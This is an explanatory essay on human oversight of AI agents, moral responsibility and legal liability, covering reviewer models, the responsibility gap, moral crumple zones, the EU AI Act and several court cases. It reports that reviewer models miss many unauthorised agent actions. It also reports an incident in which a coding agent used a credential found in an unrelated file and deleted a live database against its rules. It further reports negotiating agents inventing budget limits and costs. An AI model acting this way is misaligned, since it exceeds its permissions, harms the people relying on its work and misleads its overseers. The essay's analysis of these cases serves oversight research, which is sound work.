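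When the reviewer approves an action it should have blocked, the engineer who switched it on can explain why she chose it and which limits she set, but she never saw the action. Claude Code lists the actions it has blocked, but a wrongly approved action looks like any other approved one. Someone with the authority to change the rules therefore has to check a sample of what the reviewer approved. If nobody at the shop has that job, the shop may not learn about a mistake until a customer complains.

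A second model that reviews an agent's actions adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as the agent. If the agent attempts 100 harmful actions and the reviewer misses 10% of them, ten get through. But if 50 of them break a limit that nobody wrote down, and the reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the rest, 55 get through.

Buying the reviewer from a different company may not help with this. When Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions under the original requests, the models missed between 29% and 87% of the unauthorised actions. Even the setting that best distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions wrongly blocked 30% of the authorised ones. Stating the limits helped more, cutting the average miss rate from 58% to 9%. Also showing the reviewers what the agent's tools had returned cut it to 2%. A rule that the agent can isolate at most three servers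 doesn't depend on any of this information, so it holds even if the agent and its reviewer both mistake a backup program for an attack.

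## Responsibility without control

The person who set the limit of three isolated servers can explain why they chose it. But when an agent causes harm that no limit covered, people often blame whoever was supervising it. Whether the supervisor deserves the blame depends on what they knew and what they could have done.

Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible only if they knew the relevant facts or could have found them out, had control over what happened, and had a fair chance to act otherwise. A clerk with a whole day to review thirty claims and a clear warning on the screen meets all three conditions, but many people who supervise agents don't.

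People doing urgent work often don't have time to learn what they need to know. An engineer who has 90 seconds to isolate a server but needs 120 to read its logs has a good excuse for a wrong guess. Ignorance doesn't always excuse people, though. A clerk who had time to open the courier's report but didn't bother should have known what it contained.

Urgency can also take away control, because a stop button is useless against a command that finishes before anyone has read it.

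Repetitive work mainly limits a person's chance to act otherwise. Suppose a clerk has 600 refund claims to approve in an eight-hour shift. At two minutes each, the clerk can review only 240. If the clerk approves a claim unread and it is wrong, the clerk could have read that claim, or any other, but not all 600. Refusing to approve anything unread would leave 360 customers waiting, and the clerk might lose the job. The manager who set the workload had a much better chance to prevent the mistake.

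### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody meets the conditions. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible while it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
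3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions.
5. It is unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has adapted to the building since its installation. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works.

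Matthias thought society had to accept the gap or give up such machines, and considered giving them up unrealistic. In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejected having an expert check every result, because if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. The shop is in the same position, having bought the refund agent because it didn't have enough clerks to decide 600 claims a day.

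Most of today's agents don't quite fit Matthias's argument, because developers train the model before release and it doesn't usually change while in use. But they are hard to predict for other reasons. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the argument to them and notes that an agent may depart from its instructions because of errors, goals that differ from the user's, or hostile text planted by an outsider. The developer doesn't know what the user will ask for, and even the user can't tell how the agent will respond.

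### Three replies to Matthias

Critics can reply that somebody chose to deploy the machine. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate question. The two questions are hard to separate when the work is repetitive. A manager who knows that the refund agent gets 1% of its 600 daily claims wrong can expect about six errors a day, but can't predict which claims they will affect. By deploying the agent, the manager accepts those errors, and it is fair to ask the manager whether the savings justify them.

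This reply is weaker for rare and unfamiliar failures. An engineer who let the server agent isolate machines couldn't have listed every harmless program that might look like an attack. If the engineer took reasonable care, deploying the agent was not a fault, and the responsibility gap remains. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. As Matthias points out, society already tolerates accidents that are nobody's fault and spreads their cost through taxes and insurance. Sharing losses without blaming anyone is easier to accept when a space agency loses a vehicle on Mars than when a shop saves money by using an agent and its customers bear the losses.

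Another reply is that many people can share responsibility. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but the parents may demand an explanation and the driver owes them one.

Kiener draws a general rule from this case. A person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did everything the duty required. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. If an AI system drives the lorry, the people who may have to answer include the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the designers of its alerts and the person using it.

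Kiener's argument fills only part of the gap. It shows that people may be accountable without deserving blame, so there can still be harms for which nobody deserves blame. Making many people answerable also creates a practical problem, because each can wait for the others to answer first.

People might also accept responsibility in advance. Matthias's own rule for ordinary machines relies on such acceptance, which operators signal by using a machine as the manual prescribes. The manager could likewise sign a statement taking responsibility for whatever the refund agent does. Signing could settle who has to explain a mistake and perhaps who pays for it. But it wouldn't give the manager more knowledge or control, so it couldn't make the manager deserve blame for something unforeseeable.

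Accepting responsibility means more when the person can refuse it and has the authority to change the agent's rules or switch the agent off. If the shop makes its newest clerk responsible for 600 decisions a day, the clerk may be unable to refuse.

### Meaningful human control

Instead of looking for someone to blame afterwards, organisations can try to keep control in the first place. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe them as follows:

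- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and approval doesn't guarantee that a system meets them. The Patriot crew in Iraq decided to fire, but the system had failed to respond to the difference that mattered most to them, between a friendly aircraft and a missile. The server agent's limit tracks the engineer's reasons even while the engineer is asleep. If the engineer decides that losing five servers is tolerable and raises the limit, the agent's behaviour changes too.

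A system can follow people's immediate wishes and still ignore their broader aims. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows down and changes lanes at the right moments, but gets the driver home quickly when the driver planned to get home safely. They also imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. But over a week, it turns away mostly students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

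Someone also has to decide whose reasons the agent should respond to, and which ones. If the manager only wants to pay out as little as possible, an agent that refuses honest customers is responding to the manager's reasons. Baum and colleagues follow the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, who argues that the system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not just the ones they do act on.

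Tracing is also difficult because neither the developer, who understands the model, nor the manager, who understands the shop, understands both. Unless somebody learns enough about both, the refund agent fails the condition even if it makes few mistakes. The conditions also don't specify how closely a system must track people's reasons or how much a person must understand, so two companies could apply them to the same agent and disagree.

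### The moral crumple zone

When control is spread among many people, blame may still fall on one of them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected and some of the aircraft's automatic protections switched off, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One pilot, probably in panic, pulled the nose up. The aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down.

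The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. The control sticks didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

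French investigators described a combination of causes, including the system's feedback to the crew and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. Two of the three pilots had gained most of their experience in highly automated Airbuses, so they had less practice flying by hand.

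Elish argues that the rules for autopilots also push blame onto the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the certified equipment hasn't failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Elish acknowledges, however, that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. The case shows how a person can make a serious mistake and still receive blame that others should share. Not every failure of automation produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the error, and months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became public.

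### The safety driver in the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down just before the impact. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges.

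According to Elish, an early report by the US National Transportation Safety Board also pointed to failures in the car's software, which had not recognised the pedestrian correctly. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking system, but this was inactive while Uber's software was driving. If the system had been active, the car would probably have stopped in time.

In its final report in November 2019, the Board named the driver's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

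Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The driver fits Elish's description only in part, because the driver was supposed to watch the road and could easily have put down the phone. But the job was to watch a system that rarely needed help, which people are known to do badly. Uber designed the job, chose to have one person do it alone, and decided which braking systems would be active. The company had more time than the driver to think about the danger and more ways to reduce it, yet the criminal case was only against the driver.

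In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that without explicit roles, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. Organisations can make this less likely by deciding beforehand who is responsible for what. Longo also describes how organisations turn oversight rules into prompts on an operator's screen. The operator keeps formal responsibility but may lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

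### Can human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can therefore do harm. The policies reassure the public that someone will catch mistakes, which helps agencies adopt flawed or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the system's vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

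A reviewer who catches some of an agent's errors can still increase the total number of errors by making a manager willing to delegate more. Suppose a refund agent gets 1% of claims wrong and clerks working alone get 0.5% wrong. Without a reviewer, the manager trusts the agent with only 100 of the 600 daily claims and leaves 500 to the clerks, which produces an average of 3.5 errors a day (1 + 2.5). With a clerk approving each of the agent's decisions, the manager feels safe giving it all 600. If the clerk catches 13.6% of the agent's errors, the rate in Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands, the review prevents almost one error a day, but about 5.2 remain, more than the 3.5 without a reviewer.

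The best reply to Green is that these are problems with bad oversight, and that removing the person could be worse. If the shop has already given the agent every claim, dismissing the clerk raises the number of errors from 5.2 to 6. Customers also lose someone they can talk to. Requiring *effective* oversight could even keep flawed systems out of use, because a company would have to wait until it could show that its oversight worked. Baum and colleagues say it is wrong to deploy a high-risk agent that nobody can properly oversee.

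Green's proposal is similar. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. So the reply succeeds only if somebody measures what the reviewers catch and can withdraw the system when they catch too little. Green's objection still applies to a rule that only requires a person to be present.

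### Answering for oversight arranged in advance

If people can't judge each action as it happens, much of their responsibility has to rest on what they do before and after. Baum and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call the first part of this anticipatory oversight. The supervisor writes down what they call a normative agenda, which contains four kinds of guidance. For the refund agent it might include:

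- purposes, such as settling claims fairly and within a day
- limits on what the agent may do, such as a maximum payment and no access to payment histories
- considerations for cases the rules don't settle, such as giving long-standing customers the benefit of the doubt
- triggers for calling a person, such as any claim that mentions an injury

The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards the supervisor reads the record, looks for patterns that can't be seen in any single decision, and revises the agenda. The supervisor doesn't have to think of everything at the start but must keep learning from what the agent does.

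Baum and colleagues argue that putting an agent to work gives a person a moral duty to guard against the harms it may cause, just as driving gives a person a duty to guard against collisions. The supervisor can't watch every action, so the duty consists of writing, checking and improving the agenda. If something goes wrong, people should ask whether the agenda was adequate and whether the supervisor checked the results often enough, not whether the supervisor foresaw the particular mistake.

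The account then assigns different failures to different people. The examples apply it to the shop.

| What went wrong | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was incomplete or unsuitable | The manager gave no guidance on customers who missed the deadline because they were in hospital | The supervisor |
| Nobody checked the results properly | The record shows a pattern of wrong refusals, but the manager never reads it | The supervisor |
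| The system couldn't put the agenda into effect | The manager adds an exception, but the software doesn't pass it on to the agent | The provider of the system |
| The agent broke the agenda | The agent pays more than its limit | The provider of the system |
| Everyone did their part and harm occurred anyway | An honest customer loses money in a way nobody could have expected | The supervisor, but without blame |

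The last row uses Kiener's strict answerability, which the philosopher David Shoemaker rejects. Shoemaker argues that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against causing it. Nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity is enough. The lorry driver couldn't have avoided the child, but could have serviced the brakes and kept to the speed limit, which are ways of responding to the danger in advance. The manager has the same kind of opportunity whenever the agenda comes up for revision.

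Baum and colleagues hold that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. The supervisor and the provider may each owe the customer a full answer, so neither can avoid giving one by blaming the other.

This standard is more realistic for agents than expecting a person to notice every mistake, but it is still demanding. The manager needs time to read the records, and the records must be short and clear enough to read. Baum and colleagues also admit that agendas and inspection reports can become a show of control that changes nothing. Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents, but not cases where the supervisor is an organisation or where several people share the job, as in most businesses, including the shop.

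### PocketOS: five links in a deletion

An incident on 24 April 2026 shows how many people can contribute to one agent's mistake. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental businesses. Its programming agent, Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, deleted the company's live database. Railway, a cloud provider, stored the company's data.

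Most of what is known about the agent's behaviour comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Crane, posted on X the next day. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on the credentials and the backups.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to solve this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (2026), a blog post, points out that Crane doesn't explain what the job was or why a login problem led to a deletion instead of an error message. Crane also doesn't say whether Cursor asked for approval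 before running commands.

The agent needed a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. Crane also says all Railway's tokens had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that it wasn't obvious which to choose and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

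The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the data, which by Crane's account was gone in nine seconds. Nobody watching could have read the command, understood it and stepped in. Abdelwahab confirms that Railway carried out such requests at once, although it delayed the same deletion for 48 hours when a customer made it through the website. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee tells another customer that the 48-hour delay applies only to deletions made on the website.

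Crane says that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so they disappeared with it, and that the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane also quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

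More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway restored it the next day. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say this took 30 minutes once Cooper became involved (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). Restoring the data did not undo Saturday's disruption. By then, Crane says, people had arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, and PocketOS had spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

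At each link, at least one of the four parties could have prevented the harm or reduced it.

| Link | Founder | Cursor | Anthropic | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging task | Require approval for commands that reach outside the test system | Hold destructive commands until a person agrees | Train the model to ask when a login fails | – |
| Credential | Keep the token where the agent can't read it | Stop the agent from using keys it finds in unrelated files | Train the model not to use keys that nobody gave it | Issue narrow tokens by default |
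| Deletion | – | Block the request | – | Delay it, as on the website |
| Backups | Keep a recent copy with another company | – | – | Store customers' backups away from the original data |
| Recovery | Practise restoring data beforehand | – | – | Tell the customer at once that other copies exist |

An approval prompt might not have been enough. The command contained the word "volumeDelete" but identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. A person could have seen that the agent was about to delete something without realising it was the live database.

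Railway had the best combination of knowledge and control over the deletion. It knew that deletion requests like the agent's took effect at once, had already built a delay for deletions on its website, and extended that delay to such requests within days. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions had used an old route without the delay, but Railway had left that route open. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* described Abdelwahab's post as an apparent admission of some of the blame.

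Crane had the most control over the backups. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," but PocketOS could have known that it needed a copy elsewhere if the warning in Railway's documentation was as clear as Crane says. The company's ignorance about the token is easier to excuse because Railway accepts that the choice was confusing.

Cursor and Anthropic are harder to judge. Crane says that both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands, and that it ran one anyway. That would be a failure to follow the agenda, for which Baum and colleagues would look to the provider. But Cursor supplied the tool and Anthropic the model, and Crane's account doesn't show which company could more easily have prevented the failure. ABC News asked both for comment but published no reply from either.

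When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," and listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a statement reads like a confession but is text generated from patterns, not evidence that the agent understood what it had done. The agent also can't compensate anyone or decide to keep better backups. Headlines about a rogue AI reverse Elish's pattern by blaming the machine and obscuring the people who gave it access.

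The car-rental businesses had no say in these decisions. On Kiener's view, they can ask Crane for an explanation even if PocketOS took every reasonable precaution, and a full answer would include what the agent was working on and whether anyone had to approve its commands.

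## What the law requires and who pays

An explanation from Crane wouldn't pay the car-rental businesses for their lost Saturday. Whether anyone owes them money is a separate legal question from whether the law required a person to oversee the agent. A company can follow every oversight rule and still have to compensate a victim, or break a rule without harming anybody.

### What an overseer must be able to do

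The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and AI used in eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and justice. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screened the shop's job applicants would be.

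Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's current text, the provider (roughly, the developer) must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
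- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't make a person approve every action. It comes closest to that with remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for the police and border control.

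Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of cases per person. The engineer who needs 120 seconds to judge an attack that is over in 90 may still have a stop button, and the clerk with 600 claims a day can override any of them. A regulator could object that neither can oversee the system effectively, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define a clear standard for effective oversight or to test for it.

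The duty on automation bias is even weaker, because a clerk can know about the bias and still approve the next claim without reading it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also see a mismatch between the causes of the bias and the Act's duty to enable awareness of it. The bias comes partly from a system's design and partly from the conditions in which people use it, but the duty falls on the provider, who doesn't set the clerk's workload.

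The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer separate duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a system in one of the eight sensitive areas makes or helps make a decision about them. A court might read "necessary support" to include enough time, though the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

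Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has moved the deadline for the eight sensitive areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. In the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

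They also softened a duty that covers ordinary systems such as the refund agent. Businesses used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### When a human decision is only nominal

Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that companies planning human oversight use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, as a guide. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand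 human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A wrongly refused $40 refund may be too minor for Article 22 to apply. If the refund agent closed a customer's account for fraud and kept a $3,000 balance, the customer would have a much better case.

A company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having a clerk approve each one, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant information. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't persuaded that the review was much more than symbolic.

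The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency only calculated a score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the refund agent's recommendation could count as an automated decision if clerks almost always follow it. But clerks may follow it because it is usually right, so a court would need other evidence, such as how long they spend on each claim and what they look at.

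These rules could change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which White & Case describes as still under negotiation.

### Four routes to compensation

Victims don't usually win compensation just by showing that nobody was watching the agent. The table lists the main legal routes to compensation and what a clerk's approval would change in each.

| Route | Who may have to pay | What the victim must show | Effect of a clerk's approval |
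|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The shop | The shop owed the refund or promised it | Almost none |
| Negligence | Anyone who was careless | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable loss | Careful review helps the shop, but approving claims unread can count against it |
| Liability for those who act for an organisation | The shop, and sometimes its supplier | The act was part of the delegated work | The act becomes an employee's, and the shop answers for employees |
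| Strict product liability in the EU | The manufacturer | A defect that caused a kind of damage the law covers | None on what the manufacturer owes the victim |

If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, the customer's simplest claim is under the contract, because the shop owes the money no matter who made the mistake. The shop can also owe money it never meant to pay if the agent promises it to a customer.

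*Moffatt v. Air Canada* had similar facts, although the tribunal decided it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page linked from the reply, didn't allow claims after travel.

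Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled against the airline in February 2024. It said the argument amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and said it would comply.

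Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) caution in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that this was a straightforward consumer dispute and that the ruling doesn't bind US courts. The ruling also doesn't settle what happens when a customer has good reason to doubt the promise. If the refund agent offers $4,000 for a $40 kettle, the customer can hardly claim that it was reasonable to rely on the offer.

### Negligence and the autonomy defence

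If the refund agent wrongly reports an honest customer for fraud and the customer's bank closes their account, the customer could sue the shop for negligence. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, lists what a plaintiff must prove under the state's law: a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, a loss, and a sufficiently close causal link between the breach and the loss. The customer might argue that the shop knew the agent got 1% of claims wrong and still let it report people without a check. Courts in many places restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could defeat the claim even if the shop was careless.

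Human approval can help either side. Lee and colleagues list approval gates, access controls, logs and test records among the evidence that a company supervised its agent reasonably. But the same logs might show that one clerk approved 600 claims in eight hours, or one every 48 seconds, when a proper review takes two minutes. The shop would then struggle to argue that the approval was a safeguard, especially since experiments have shown that people often approve things without checking. If the clerk had enough time but missed an obvious mistake, the shop would usually have to pay for the clerk's negligence.

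The bill, AB 316, became section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers everyone from the model's developer to the shop that uses it.

Defendants keep their other defences. The shop could still argue that the fraud report didn't cause the bank's decision, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the developer was more at fault. TechNet, an association of technology executives, warned that the bill risked creating strict liability, which applies even when a defendant wasn't careless. That warning doesn't fit the final text well, because the California Legislature amended the bill to say explicitly that these defences remain.

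It will be harder to separate the forbidden argument from the permitted ones, because defendants can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself but may still be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The legislature's analysis says the bill seeks to block the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the law still expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. The analysis also says that no court had tested the autonomy defence, so banning it may have little practical effect.

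### Strict product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* explains that software and AI systems now count as products, and that a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts can consider how the product keeps learning after its release.

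The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, or if the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of Article 14 could therefore help a victim prove a defect, but only once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. In technically complex cases, the burden of proof can also shift to the manufacturer if the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

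The directive won't help most of the refund agent's victims, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and a wrongly refused refund is a purely financial loss. It also wouldn't have covered PocketOS, even in Europe, because only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for data they use professionally. Someone whose personal agent deleted their family photographs would have a better claim.

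If the directive does apply, a person's approval of the agent's action doesn't release the manufacturer from liability to the victim. The manufacturer owes full compensation even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover part of it from that person. It can owe less if the victim was also at fault. A user who approved the deletion of their own photographs could therefore receive less than a user whose photographs were deleted with a repair shop clerk's approval.

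A business that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service becomes its manufacturer under the directive. A shop that retrains the agent's model might have done that, but one that only writes a refund policy for the agent probably hasn't.

In 2025 the EU dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims. Each country's own law still governs those claims.

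### Liability for those who act for an organisation

Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit as part of their work, even if the employer was careful. In *The Phantom Agent*, a paper from Stanford's centre for legal informatics, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts can reach a similar result for AI agents without treating them as persons. They call these agents phantoms because their actions have legal effects even though the law doesn't recognise them as able to bear responsibility.

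A company that gives a human agent discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it, even in ways the company didn't expect. Gervais and Nay see no reason to lift that risk when the agent is software, because the company usually knows more about the system than its customers do. On this view, a shop that tells its AI agent to "settle the complaints fairly" is exposed to more liability than one that tells it to "refund unopened items within 30 days", because the first instruction leaves the agent more discretion.

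One study used 100 simulated negotiations to test how far AI agents go beyond their instructions. The agents invented budget limits and costs that their instructions hadn't mentioned. Under agency law, a company is generally liable for false statements that its representatives make within their authority, so a shop could be liable if its refund agent invented a deadline to discourage claims.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

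- how much initiative the system takes
- how persistently it pursues a goal
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky or sensitive its setting is

The refund agent would score fairly high on the first four factors and low on the fifth, though Lee and colleagues point out that the factors aren't an established legal test. The comparison with employees is also difficult because an employer pays when an employee has done something wrong, and courts decide whether an employee was careless by comparing them with a reasonable person. For the refund agent, courts would have to decide whether to compare it with a reasonable clerk, with other agents, or with neither.

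*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the supplier of a decision-making system can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that companies using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 positions, in one case at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In January 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Mobley hadn't shown Workday to be an employment agency. That July, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the claim that Workday was its customers' agent proceed.

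According to the law firm Proskauer, the judge relied on the allegation that employers had handed Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". Akin, another law firm, says the ruling depended heavily on how much the software decided automatically. Human review could therefore help a supplier, since Workday would look more like the seller of a filing system if recruiters had read each application and made up their own minds. But the ruling concerns anti-discrimination law and doesn't make every supplier liable for its customers' decisions.

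No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated, and Workday says the software considers only qualifications. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that Judge Lin has let Mobley represent rejected applicants aged 40 or older who choose to join the age claim. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 the judge also allowed disability and California-law claims to go ahead. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through the software. Employers that used it can also be liable.

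### A distracted driver and a defective design

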